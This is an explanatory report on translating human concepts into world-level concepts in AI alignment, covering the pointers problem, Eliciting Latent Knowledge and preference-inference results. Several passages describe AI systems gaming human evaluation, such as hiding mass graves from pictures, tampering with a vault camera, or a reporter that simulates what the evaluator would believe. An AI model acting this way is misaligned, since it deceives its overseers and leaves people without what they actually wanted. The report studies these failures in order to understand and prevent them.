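# Reasonable translation in AI alignment: which external concept matches what a person means, and why success is hard to measure

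## Personal concepts, universal concepts and the gap between them

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. One of its problems is how to translate people's concepts into claims about the world. People apply their concepts based on what they see, hear and remember, but they want those concepts to be true of the world, including the parts they will never check. So someone has to say what it would mean for a concept to hold whether or not anybody is looking, and usually many answers fit. A *reasonable translation* is an answer that adequately captures what the person meant. There is no agreed account of what makes an answer adequate.

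An AI system told to achieve something will work towards a particular reading of the instruction, and a capable system may satisfy that reading in ways the user never thought to rule out. If the reading is slightly wrong, the system can satisfy it completely and still not give the user what they asked for. The subject here is one person's concept, and even a request for one apple raises plenty of difficulty. How to combine the wishes of many people is a separate question.

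### Ontologies and concepts

In philosophy, "ontology" is the study of what exists, including whether there are numbers and whether a hole is a thing in its own right. In alignment writing, the word usually means the connected set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world.

A concept is a function that takes some information and returns a verdict, usually yes or no, sometimes a number for how far the concept applies. "Equilateral triangle" takes in whether a figure is a triangle and how long its sides are, and returns yes if it is a triangle with equal sides. "Triangle" and "side length" are also concepts with their own inputs, which is why the concepts in an ontology are connected. Each unit in a neural network computes its output from the outputs of the previous layer, so by this definition the network is also an ontology, though most of its concepts have no name in any human language.

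One can also describe a concept by the cases it accepts. LessWrong's *Ontology*, a reference entry on a web forum where much alignment theory first appears, defines an ontology as a collection of sets of possible objects. In its example, two English speakers, Alice and Bob, each have a set of things they would count as chairs. The two sets differ a little at the edges, but they overlap so heavily that Alice can talk to Bob about chairs without trouble. The entry adds that both ontologies must be sparse. If Alice and Bob each had astronomically many overlapping sets, seeing the same few chairs would give them no reason to settle on similar groupings.

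The function and the set carry the same information, because the set consists of every possible case for which the function returns yes.

### What information a concept may use

A dictionary defines "apple" using other words, which doesn't help a reader who knows none of them. For a concept to apply to anything, it must at some point depend on information about the world. This section distinguishes concepts by how much of that information they may use.

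A *personal concept* is one that an agent computes only from what that agent perceives. A person's concept of an apple starts from light on the retina, pressure on the fingertips and perhaps a taste. After many layers of processing, the person judges that the thing in front of them is an apple. The computation can also use memory and reasoning. Someone who saw five apples in a basket and now sees three on the table can infer from those perceptions that two are left in the basket, without seeing those two. They can also use what other people tell them.

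A *universal concept* can depend on any fact about the world, whether or not anyone can observe it. For an apple, these facts include the cells under its skin, the tree it grew on and everything that has happened to it since. A universal concept of an apple can therefore exclude a wax apple that looks real, because it can depend on what the object is made of.

There is more than one universal concept of an apple, rather than a single real one that a person's own concept copies imperfectly, because full information does not settle where to draw the line. One universal concept includes only fruit that grew on an apple tree. Another also includes an object that a machine has printed cell by cell to the same structure. A third includes both but excludes any apple that someone has injected with poison. These concepts classify some objects differently, though none of them relies on a factual error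 about any object.

Nobody can apply a universal concept to the actual world, because brains and computers are inside the world and receive only a very small part of the information in it. But a universal concept lets us state exactly what it would mean for a method of judging to succeed. It can also be applied wherever someone stipulates all the facts. For example, a programmer who writes a toy world containing real and fake apples knows which are which, and can check a simulated shopper's verdicts against them. It is unclear how well success in the toy world carries over to a real kitchen, so the objection that a standard no one can consult seems useless still has some force. The objection also points out that people seem to get by without such a standard. Nobody can score a forecast of human society ten thousand years from now, yet people think some ways of making one are better than others.

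### Comparing the two kinds

A personal concept and a universal concept take different inputs, so we cannot compare them directly. We can make them comparable by redefining the personal concept as a set of states of the whole world.

Take the concept "there is an apple on the table". Go through every possible state of the world, ask what the person would perceive in it, and ask whether they would then judge that there is an apple on the table. Collect the states where they would. If $o(w)$ stands for what the person perceives in state $w$, and $c$ for their personal concept, the set is

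$$C = \{\, w : c(o(w)) = \text{yes} \,\}$$

A universal concept $T$ is already a set of world states. Both sets therefore lie in the same space, so it makes sense to ask how much they overlap.

The gap exists because $C$ is computed from the person's perceptions. If two states of the world give the person exactly the same perceptions, $C$ must contain both or neither. For example, $C$ can't include a real apple on the table but exclude a good wax one seen from the same chair in the same light, while $T$ can. Picking up the object or biting it would distinguish some states that looked alike, but nobody's perceptions come close to distinguishing them all. So for most things a person might want to be true, no concept computed from their perceptions will match exactly.

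$C$ is also a set of world states, so it is a universal concept. It is the most obvious candidate for a translation, called the *literal translation*, and is true in exactly those states where the person would judge that their concept applies.

### Correspondence, accuracy and robustness

A *correspondence* is a pair of one personal and one universal concept that tend to apply to the same things. Animals rely on such pairs. A young animal, for example, needs nourishing food but cannot perceive nourishment. It can perceive that something tastes good, and food that tastes good is nourishing often enough to keep the animal alive.

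The *accuracy* of a correspondence is how often the two concepts agree, given how likely each situation is. In the notation above,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - P(C \text{ but not } T) - P(T \text{ but not } C)$$

where the first probability covers false positives, such as wax that passes for fruit, and the second covers real apples that the person fails to recognise. The probabilities come from the environment, which has a consequence worth working through. Suppose a shopper looks over 1,000 objects at a grocer's, 300 of them apples, and makes five mistakes: she takes three wax apples for real and passes over two misshapen real ones. Her accuracy is 99.5%. Send her to a theatre's prop store, where 300 of the 1,000 objects are wax apples and none is real. If she takes all the wax for fruit and gets everything else right, her accuracy is 70%. Nothing in her head has changed, and neither has the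 universal concept.

*Robustness* is how well the agreement between the two concepts survives when someone optimises for one of them. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes the usual failure. If a supplier earns money for every object the shopper takes for an apple, and wax apples cost less than real ones, the supplier will deliver wax apples. If growing fruit is the cheapest way to pass her inspection, the agreement holds and may even improve. But there are usually many ways to fool a person, and the agreement fails if any one of them is easier than supplying real apples. Graded scores make the problem worse, because extremely high scores are hard to earn honestly, while a trick that works at all may earn any score.

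### The pointers problem

The difficulty these terms describe is older than the terms. *The Pointers Problem* (John Wentworth, 2020) describes it using latent variables, which are quantities in a model of the world that the model's user infers rather than observes. People infer trees, cars and other people's moods from the photon counts their eyes supply and the vibrations their ears supply. They infer atoms too, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Wentworth argues that people's values are almost entirely about latent variables, such as trees and other people, and hardly at all about photon counts.

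He makes the point with an idealised agent that stands in for a human. The agent has a model of the world, made up of variables $X$ linked by cause and effect, and a utility function $u(X)$ that rates each assignment of values to those variables. It picks the actions with the highest expected utility according to its model. The agent evaluates its model lazily, meaning it works out a part only when it needs that part. It never has to compute $u$ in full, only how $u$ changes with the things its actions affect. So its utility can depend on variables it will never think about, just as a person can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet. The agent also doesn't need to find out how things went. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and never learn whether they are.

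Two claims about this agent's values both look true but are hard to reconcile. The inputs to its values are not complete physical descriptions of the world, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Nor are they the agent's own estimates, since people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. That leaves happiness as it figures in the agent's model. But happiness in this sense is defined only inside the model, so it is unclear what it would mean for the agent's values to be *actually* satisfied in the world. Wentworth calls this a type error, a programming term for giving a function the wrong kind of input, such as text where it needs a number. His example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts and wants them really to be happy, rather than merely to believe that they are. The example raises the question of what a helpful AI should do for this person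 if there are no ghosts.

The pointers problem is the general form of that question. Which functions of which variables, in the world or in some other agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in this agent's model, if any do? And what does "correspond" mean, precisely enough to serve as an objective for an AI? The name comes from the way people experience a tree as a thing out there rather than as a variable in their model, as though the variable pointed to the thing. The problem is to say what the variable points to. Sometimes the answer is probably nothing, as with ghosts and perpetual motion machines. "Tree" seems much more likely to point to something, because it picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and that even an alien could notice.

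In Wentworth's example, an AI optimises a person's estimate of how good a world is, rather than how good it actually is. The AI shows the person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. If the pictures don't reveal it, the person ranks that world no lower than the others. If a few pictures show mass graves, the person ranks it lower, but the AI may learn only that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

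One possible fix is to have the person rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. Wentworth thinks this might work for a reasoner with an accurate model, unlimited computing power and a clear idea of where each action fits into that model. People have none of these, and some actions may not fit into their model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern person's. Observing people's choices is not enough either, because choices depend on people's estimates, including mistaken ones, and give no evidence about how much people value strangers whom their choices cannot affect.

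He also finds his own diagnosis awkward. The claim that the AI in the genocide case optimised an estimate and missed the real value assumes that there is a real value, which is what a solution to the pointers problem would have to supply.

Wentworth's argument uses an idealised agent that has a causal model and maximises a utility function. The idealisation helps him show that there is a problem, because the problem arises even though the agent has no biases or conflicting desires. He writes that "it's not the 'values' part that's conceptually difficult, it's the 'pointers' part." No human is such an agent, though, and Wentworth concedes that working inside a single formal model is a drawback.

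### Where the vocabulary comes from

A single author proposed the division into personal and universal concepts on LessWrong in October 2024, building partly on Wentworth's post. The division is not standard, like nearly all vocabulary in this area. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, Del Rivo (2024) introduces a set of questions about what an agent's ontology is and warns that some of the terminology differs from what other alignment writers use. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Richard Ngo (2026) uses "ontology" much more broadly than the definition above, applying it to the shared outlook of whole research communities.

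In this report, "translation" means translation into a universal concept. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, instead considers whether human concepts can be "faithfully and robustly translated" into the internal ontology of a powerful AI. In this report's terms, that is another personal ontology, since an AI also has only its own inputs to go on. Even a perfect translation of that kind could leave the AI mistaking wax for fruit exactly when the human would.

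The 2024 proposal does make it easier to see that Wentworth's word "correspond" has to cover both statistical agreement and being what the person meant, and that a concept can meet one condition without the other. If none of the apples at the shopper's grocer is poisoned or printed, her personal concept agrees equally often with a universal concept that accepts poisoned apples, one that rejects them, and one that accepts printed apples. Her accuracy is 99.5% whichever of them one picks, although at most one can be exactly what she had in mind. However, Wentworth's wording allows for the answer that a concept points to nothing, which is easy to forget when looking for the best translation.

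The *intended concept* is the personal concept whose satisfaction a person wants in the world, and a *candidate* is any universal concept that someone proposes as its translation. The 2024 post's definition of an aligned AI depends on there being a candidate that is a "faithful translation" of the intended concept. The post explicitly leaves open what makes a translation faithful.

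## The literal translation and why it is usually rejected

The literal translation of "there is an apple on the table" is the set $C$ of states in which the person would judge that there is one. The 2024 post calls this the "trivial" translation. Her judgements determine it completely, so nobody has to search for it.

It also agrees perfectly with her personal concept. When $T = C$, both error terms in the accuracy formula are zero, since no state can lie both inside $C$ and outside it. Her accuracy is then 100% both at the grocer's and in the theatre's prop store. The agreement is perfectly robust too. A supplier who looks for the cheapest objects that she will take for apples is looking for the cheapest way to make the literal translation true, so no trick can make the two disagree. If a translation only had to agree with the personal concept, the literal translation would be good enough.

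### The argument against it

The usual case against the literal translation has four premises:

1. The person wants there to be an apple on the table, and not merely to judge that there is one.
2. In some states of the world there is no apple on the table, but she would judge that there is. A good wax apple produces such a state.
3. The literal translation is true in those states.
4. A reasonable translation of what she wants is false in states where she plainly hasn't got it.

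The literal translation is therefore not reasonable. Premise 3 is just the definition, but one could try to weaken premise 2 by counting everything she will ever perceive, so that a wax apple stops qualifying once she bites into it. This helps with apples she is going to eat, but not with a bowl of fruit on a high shelf or with Wentworth's missing person, whose fate nobody will ever learn.

So the argument depends mostly on premise 1, and the evidence for it is how people choose and how they talk. If the shopper is offered a real apple or a slightly cheaper wax one, with a guarantee that she will never notice the difference, she will normally pay for the real one. If she does discover a fake, she says "I thought it was an apple", whereas under the literal translation she should say that it was an apple until she bit it.

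The literal translation also gives odd results when nobody is cheating. If someone eats the apple while she is out of the room, she would still judge from memory that it is there, so the literal translation stays true until she comes back. If she has never heard of the room, the literal translation is false even if there is an apple on the table. In general, if a concept is true exactly when she would apply it, she can never misapply it. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of misrepresentation.

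### Killings that stay out of the news

Wentworth's example of the AI that ranks worlds by showing pictures of them shows how a system could end up with the literal translation without anyone intending it. Suppose the person sorts worlds into good and bad according to the pictures. There are four kinds of world to consider:

| Is there mass killing? | Do the pictures show mass graves? | Her verdict |
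|---|---|---|
| No | No | Good |
| Yes | Yes | Bad |
| Yes | No | Good |
| No | Yes, as a hoax | Bad |

What the pictures show predicts her verdict in all four rows, while whether there is killing predicts it in only two. An AI that learns only from her verdicts will therefore fit them best by learning that she objects to mass graves in pictures. When it then looks for worlds she would call good, it can prevent either the killing or the coverage, and preventing the coverage may well be easier. It could do this even though she answered every question sincerely and never said that she prefers secret killings.

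In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth adds that more data of the same kind would not be enough, because people's values depend on hidden differences between things that look alike, such as a smile and a grimace that resembles one.

In the third row of the table, the person makes a mistake. One natural remedy is to ask her only about worlds she can judge correctly and hope the AI learns what she meant. The best-known study of this remedy is five years old.

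### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has an AI running its locks, doors and other machinery. The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief leave a fake diamond, or feed the camera a false picture. If they produce the same footage, they get the same rating, and the AI is optimising for the literal translation of "the diamond is safe".

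More cameras would help for a while, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* expresses doubt that they would hold up against sufficiently sophisticated plans. It also describes adding ever more sensors to protect a diamond from one's own security system as unappealing. It proposes using what the predictor has already worked out. To predict that the screen will go on showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The proposal adds a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions by drawing on the predictor's internal computation. People train the reporter on cases so simple that they are sure of the answers, then ask it about cases they can't follow. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the reporter to answer from what the predictor "knows".

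"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" models both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets to work out what the reporter might learn. A Bayes net is a set of variables with links that show which depend on which, and a reasoner can use it to infer the hidden variables from the visible ones. Two kinds of reporter matter in this model.

The *direct translator* converts the values that the predictor has inferred into values of the human's variables. The human may have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor may have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which of the human's values includes that point.

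The *human simulator* is the literal translation in the form of a trained network. It takes only what a human could see, the footage and the list of actions, and reproduces the inference a human would make from them. It computes $c(o(w))$, so it answers yes in exactly the cases in $C$. The direct translator comes as close to the right universal concept as the predictor's knowledge allows, but it would also give the wrong answer about a theft that the predictor itself failed to detect.

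On the training cases both reporters give the same answers, because people can see what is going on. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors, and here reducing errors doesn't favor either reporter. If people mislabel even one case, the human simulator copies their mistake and scores better, just as the pictures did better than the killings in the table above. Without mistakes the two tie, and it seems unclear which one training would find. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals from a contest on the problem, shows why the tie matters by comparing two worlds. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show it in place. The footage is identical, so the human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

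Christiano and colleagues tried to break the tie and found a counterexample to each attempt. In one, a person tampers with the vault and then labels the footage herself, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer gets some answers wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate an unusually thorough viewer who checks every software weakness that any human could think of. That reporter would pass this test but fail once the AI used physics that no human understands. In another attempt, training penalises complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. That penalty stops working once the predictor's own model is so large that translating out of it is more complicated than simulating a human. They remained hopeful and expected significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

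All of this depends on knowing which answers are right, and ELK can stipulate them because whoever invents the story decides where the diamond is. ELK also restricts itself to "narrow" questions, which have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows what happened, and counts a reporter as failing only if its answer is plainly wrong. It argues that narrow questions may be enough for safety. If an AI keeps people safe while they grow wiser, they can settle the hard questions later, and if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

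That is a sensible way to study training, but it means ELK gives no method for choosing a translation. ELK states in a footnote that its authors cannot say precisely what the direct translator's functions should do, "or even why we should expect them to exist". It does give a very clear case against the literal translation, since hardly anyone who had asked for a safe diamond would accept a hacked camera.

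### What later work has added

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument about the two reporters into theorems. They count an answer as honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable. They rename the human simulator the *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator that checks the answers need not be human. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every AI that maximizes the training reward is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, any training method that does not favor any AI over an equally capable one *may* produce an evaluation simulator.

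In one example, an AI learns to tell correct code from incorrect code using an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The AI then encounters code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. For the first time, "the engineer would call this code correct" is true while "this code is correct" is false.

The theorem about perfect feedback is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It gives no probability, and it assumes indifference between solutions that fit equally well, whereas real training methods favour some over others. It rules out certainty from behaviour alone, and the paper lists methods that look inside the network as one way forward. The paper also assumes that the AI and its developers share one set of variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them, so the translation has already been chosen before the proof begins.

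Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar wavering in real training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, they tested language models at successive stages of training. The prompt first gave claims that are obviously true or false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. "Is true" and "sounds true" fit these examples equally well. Then came claims on which the two differ, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, which is true but sounds false. The models switched back and forth between the two readings as training went on, sometimes very abruptly, with no steady improvement. In a similar test, models could either do sums or continue a pattern in the earlier answers, such as 1, 2, 3. One model went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 81.7% while training on about 40 billion more words and word fragments, roughly 2% of its training text up to then. Larger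 models did better but still had this problem. The study is only an analogue of the vault, since people know the facts about Mercury, but it suggests that which of two equally good readings a model follows can depend on accidents of its training.

Other researchers have looked inside models with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe for claims that people of a past era believed was almost unrelated to a probe for truth. This is mildly encouraging, because a model that represents "people believed this" separately from "this is true" at least contains something a direct translator could use. The same paper warns that truth probes may instead track how coherent or likely a statement is. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) raises the possibility that such probes find what the model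 believes, which can differ from the facts. A probe of that kind would find the AI's personal concept, including the AI's errors.

Asking the model directly may also work better than it used to. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that, at least for the best models, one direct question about a probability recovers over 90% of the predictive value of the belief researchers infer from many of the model's responses. But that belief is also inferred from the model's outputs, so a model that consistently simulated a human would do well on this measure too.

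Two recent proposals would change what the AI trains on. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model to answer for evaluators of varying reliability, so that users can later ask it to answer as if for an ideal one. This replaces the literal translation with, roughly, "what an ideal evaluator would judge". Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would rewrite the training data so that most ordinary text appears as "someone claimed $x$". They would keep the plain statement "$x$" for direct measurements, proofs and the like, and for hypotheses whose probability the AI should estimate. "She judges that there is an apple" and "there is an apple" would then be separate variables, and a question could name the one it is about. Bengio and colleagues present this as a requirement and do not yet have a finished algorithm. A separate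 variable for "there is an apple" also doesn't settle whether an apple from a printer counts. They say only that the variable's meaning has to come from the wider pattern of evidence, not from the wording alone.

### Concepts that depend on judgement

The argument against the literal translation doesn't work for some concepts. Suppose the person asks a cleaner to make the living room look tidy to her, and the cleaner pushes everything into a cupboard. She may be annoyed when she opens the cupboard, but she won't conclude that the room had only seemed to look tidy, because it did look tidy to her. Premise 2 requires a fake, a state in which she judges that the concept applies when it doesn't, and this concept doesn't allow one. The literal translation is what she asked for, or very nearly.

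It is only nearly right because she sometimes leaves the house. While she is at work she perceives her office, so on a strict reading the living room doesn't look any way to her. Presumably she wants the living room to be in a state where it *would* look tidy if she walked in, which is a slightly different universal concept.

"Funny" is harder to translate. If she watches a film and finds it funny, no hidden fact about the script will show that she was wrong. But if she inhales laughing gas, she may find a weather forecast hilarious and the next day put that down to the gas. So her judgement seems to be part of what "funny" means, provided she makes it under suitable conditions, such as being sober and paying attention. Philosophers call concepts like this response-dependent. If the literal translation leaves out the conditions, an AI could satisfy it by giving her the gas, but including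 them means someone has to choose among candidates again. They would have to decide, for example, whether a joke counts if she laughs only after a friend explains it, or if the AI has spent a year coarsening her sense of humour so that she now laughs, while sober, at things she used to find stupid.

It also matters whose judgement the concept depends on. If the mother wants a birthday card that her daughter will find funny, the daughter's reaction is a fact that the mother can get wrong. A polite laugh would satisfy the mother's literal translation, though it isn't what she wanted. Bengio and colleagues propose a scheme that admits only statements that are either true or false, and "the card is funny" arguably qualifies only once we specify who finds it funny.

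A rough test is to tell the person everything afterwards and see whether she withdraws her judgement. She withdraws "apple" when she learns about the wax, but not "looked tidy to me" when she learns about the cupboard. She also withdraws "funny" when she learns about the gas, although she has learned nothing new about the forecast. The test is far from perfect, because her reply is another judgement that an AI could influence. Many ordinary requests also combine both kinds of concept. In "a nice-looking apple", the literal translation works for "nice-looking" but not for "apple".

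### Many candidates remain

The argument holds for "apple" and for most of what people want from the world outside their heads. But the literal translation is the only universal concept that agrees with the person in every environment. Any other candidate $T$ differs from $C$ in at least one state, and in an environment where that state is certain to occur, the accuracy of $T$ is zero. Accepting the argument therefore means tolerating some disagreement with the person, and it doesn't determine where that disagreement should be.

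Even if the possible situations fall into only ten kinds, each of which a candidate can include or exclude, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidates, and only one is literal. Many of the others are silly, such as the concept that includes only wax apples. But many sensible ones differ from the literal one only in cases that are rare or that she could not recognise.

If a person would notice nothing wrong with a wax apple, an apple that is rotten inside, or a diamond whose carbon atoms someone has exchanged one by one over many years, the literal translation accepts all three. Almost everybody would reject the wax apple, which rules out every candidate translation that accepts it, including the literal one.

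The rotten apple is still botanically an apple. It will do if she is arranging a still life, but if she is hungry, a translation that accepts it gives her something she can't eat. "Fit to eat" seems to have been an unspoken part of her request rather than part of what she means by "apple". If so, picking the translation takes some idea of what she wanted the apple for, as well as her concept of an apple.

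The diamond is the hardest of the three cases. It is still carbon in the same arrangement, and a jeweller would pay the same price for it. The owner has lost nothing if she only wanted something to sell, but if it was her grandmother's, she might or might not feel robbed, and she may have no view until someone asks. Christiano and colleagues exclude this case from ELK because it is not a central example of theft. They discuss a similar puzzle in which someone replaces a chair piece by piece over a minute. They leave open whether it is the same chair, and insist only that an AI must not explain the chair's unchanged look by saying that nothing has happened to it.

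The owner would surely want to know that the atoms had been exchanged. But knowing how the diamond came to look the same does not settle whether it is still the diamond she asked the vault to protect. Her past judgements do not settle this either, because she has never knowingly had to judge a case like this.

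## Why no measure of success is obvious

A *measure of success* is a rule that scores candidates so that the best translation gets the best score. With such a rule, someone could score the candidate that accepts an exchange of the diamond's atoms and the candidate that rejects it, then choose the higher-scoring one without asking the owner how she feels about the exchange. Several rules come to mind: agreement with the person, simplicity, what she would say if she knew more, and how well things turn out. A small example with apples shows how these rules behave.

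### Agreement with the person

Suppose a shopper looks at 1,000 scenes, all equally likely, and judges in each whether there is an apple in front of her.

| What the scene holds | Number of scenes | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A sound apple that she recognises | 72 | Apple |
| An apple that is rotten inside | 8 | Apple |
| A wax apple | 10 | Apple |
| A sound but misshapen apple | 5 | No apple |
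| No apple of any kind | 905 | No apple |

The literal translation is true exactly when she would say "apple", so it agrees with her in every scene. "Real apple" differs from her verdict in 15 scenes (the ten with wax and the five with misshapen fruit), so it scores 98.5%. "Edible apple" differs in those 15 and the eight with rotten apples, so it scores 97.7%.

Now the dishonest supplier adds 900 scenes with wax apples, all realistic enough to fool her. The table shows the scores before and after, and includes two less plausible candidates for comparison.

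| Candidate | Original 1,000 scenes | With 900 more wax apples |
|---|---|---|
| Literal translation | 100% | 100% |
| "Apple, real or wax" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "Real apple" | 98.5% | 51.8% |
| "Edible apple" | 97.7% | 51.4% |
| "There is never an apple" | 91.0% | 47.9% |

The literal translation scores highest on accuracy. It also scores highest on robustness, because the supplier's fraud doesn't lower its score but reduces the sensible candidates' scores by nearly half. Disqualifying the literal translation by decree doesn't help much, because "apple, real or wax" then comes first. The scores are also less informative than they look. A candidate under which there are no apples anywhere gets 91%, because most scenes don't contain one.

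If a grower adds 900 sound apples that she recognises, "real apple" rises to 99.2% and "edible apple" to 98.8%, but the literal translation stays at 100%. The problem therefore remains even if one objects that the supplier was optimising for the wrong thing. The 2024 post avoids it because its definition of an aligned AI requires robust agreement between the universal concept and the *AI's* concept, and makes faithfulness to the human's concept a separate condition.

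To score candidates only on scenes where she isn't mistaken, one has to decide which of her verdicts are mistakes, and that already requires preferring some candidates to others. Without the 15 scenes that involve wax or misshapen fruit, the literal translation and "real apple" tie at 100%, and "edible apple" gets 99.2%. But whoever removes only those scenes has already decided that calling wax an apple is a mistake and calling a rotten apple an apple is not. Someone who thinks both are mistakes will remove eight more scenes and get a three-way tie.

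### Simplicity

Perhaps the best translation is the one that gives the simplest overall explanation of her verdicts, including the mistaken ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) tested this idea on the closely related problem of working out what people want from what they do. The usual method assumes that people pursue their goals optimally or nearly so, which they don't. Introducing an interview with the researcher Rohin Shah, Filan (2020) notes that one could instead program in exactly how people fall short, but that nobody knows this.

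Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what she wants. The planner $p$ turns those wants into actions, and contains all her rationality and biases. Her policy $\pi$ specifies what she does in every situation, and a pair fits her if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so watching her for longer won't help.

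Their opening result is that every reward function fits her behaviour $\pi$, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$. The proof is trivial, as they say, but the consequences are bad. Whatever an AI does on her behalf, there is some reward function, consistent with her behaviour, by which it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

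Results like this usually go away once one prefers simple explanations, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and show that three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit:

- She wants nothing, and her planner outputs $\pi$ whatever she wants.
- She wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for her actual action and 0 for any other, and her planner picks whatever pays most immediately.
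- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and her planner always picks the worst option.

On these accounts, if the shopper takes home a wax apple, she didn't care what she took, or wanted that exact lump of wax, or was trying as hard as she could to avoid it. All of them leave out the possibility that she wanted an apple and made a mistake.

No pair that fits, including the sensible one, can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself, because applying $p$ to $R$ produces $\pi$ with almost no extra code. Each of the three absurd pairs can be built from $\pi$ with a few more lines, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

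A sensible pair also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of her would have to include facts like that. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is probably well above the minimum, and they give supporting arguments but no proof.

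They also show that simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from the reverse of her goals. Suppose a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ together fit her behavior, and let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$. Then $(-p, -R)$ fits too, since the two minus signs cancel, and it is almost as simple, since adding them takes hardly any code.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, which weakens these results somewhat. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair can be written as a single character. The results apply to languages in which a few basic operations, such as swapping a sign or picking the largest number, are short. This restriction seems fair, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

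*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short post about the paper, explains why the problem is worse here than in physics. If invisible angels pushed every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, no experiment could distinguish the angel theory from Einstein's, and a physicist could use either one to make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but an AI may act very differently depending on which one it uses. A commenter gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. We might want an AI to infer that she would rather drink less and can't manage it. By similar reasoning, an AI could infer that people want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it.

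The same construction works for translation, with her verdicts replacing her actions, a universal concept $T$ replacing the reward function, and a model of her mistakes replacing the planner. "The literal translation, and she is never wrong" corresponds to the pair in which she wants exactly what she does. "There is no apple, and she is always wrong about it" corresponds to the reversed pair, in which $T$ rejects everything the literal translation accepts.

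A more generous test would add the length of the concept to the length of a list of the scenes where she departs from it, and favor the concept with the shorter total. Picking out one scene from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the 15 exceptions to "real apple" add about 150 bits. The literal translation has no exceptions, but it has to include a description of how she gets from light on the retina to a verdict. "Real apple" correctly wins under this test, because that description would surely take far more than 150 bits.

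"Apple, real or wax" has only five exceptions, which take 50 bits to list. At eight bits a character, " or wax" adds 56 bits to the description but removes 100 bits of exceptions, so this concept is a better candidate than "real apple". However, a short rule, "wax fools her", could replace the list of ten wax scenes, and it takes about as many bits as adding wax to the concept. The two descriptions are then almost equally long, but one treats wax as part of what she means and the other treats it as her mistake. "Edible apple" needs more exceptions and a longer description than "real apple", so it is a worse candidate even if she is hungry.

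In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano makes the same complaint about attempts to learn values from unlimited data on human behaviour. These attempts must separate the good part of human decisions from the bad part, but the approach gives no guidance on how to do it. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Observation alone can't supply these *normative assumptions*, as they call them, but they hope that a small set, together with enough data, would allow an AI to infer the rest.

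### What she would say if she knew more

The shopper withdraws "apple" when someone tells her about the wax. A natural measure is to score candidates against the verdicts she would give after learning more facts. Here are the scores on the original 1,000 scenes, where the literal translation still translates her unaided verdicts.

| What she knows when she judges | Literal translation | "Real apple" | "Edible apple" |
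|---|---|---|---|
| Only what she sees | 100% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Also what each object is made of | 98.5% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Also which apples are rotten, and she rejects those | 97.7% | 99.2% | 100% |

This improves on plain agreement. Once she knows what each object is made of, the supplier's 900 wax apples count against the literal translation, whose score falls to 51.8%, while "real apple" still scores 100%. But each candidate has the highest score in one row of the table, so the result depends on how much someone tells her.

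Her answer also depends on the question. If someone shows her a rotten apple and asks "Is this an apple?", she will probably say yes. If they ask "Is this what you wanted?", she may say no. Facts that seem irrelevant to the translation could also change her answer. Suppose she learns that the grower underpays his pickers, and she sends the apple back. "Apple from a fair employer" would then match her informed verdicts better than "real apple", although she had never thought about pickers when she asked for an apple.

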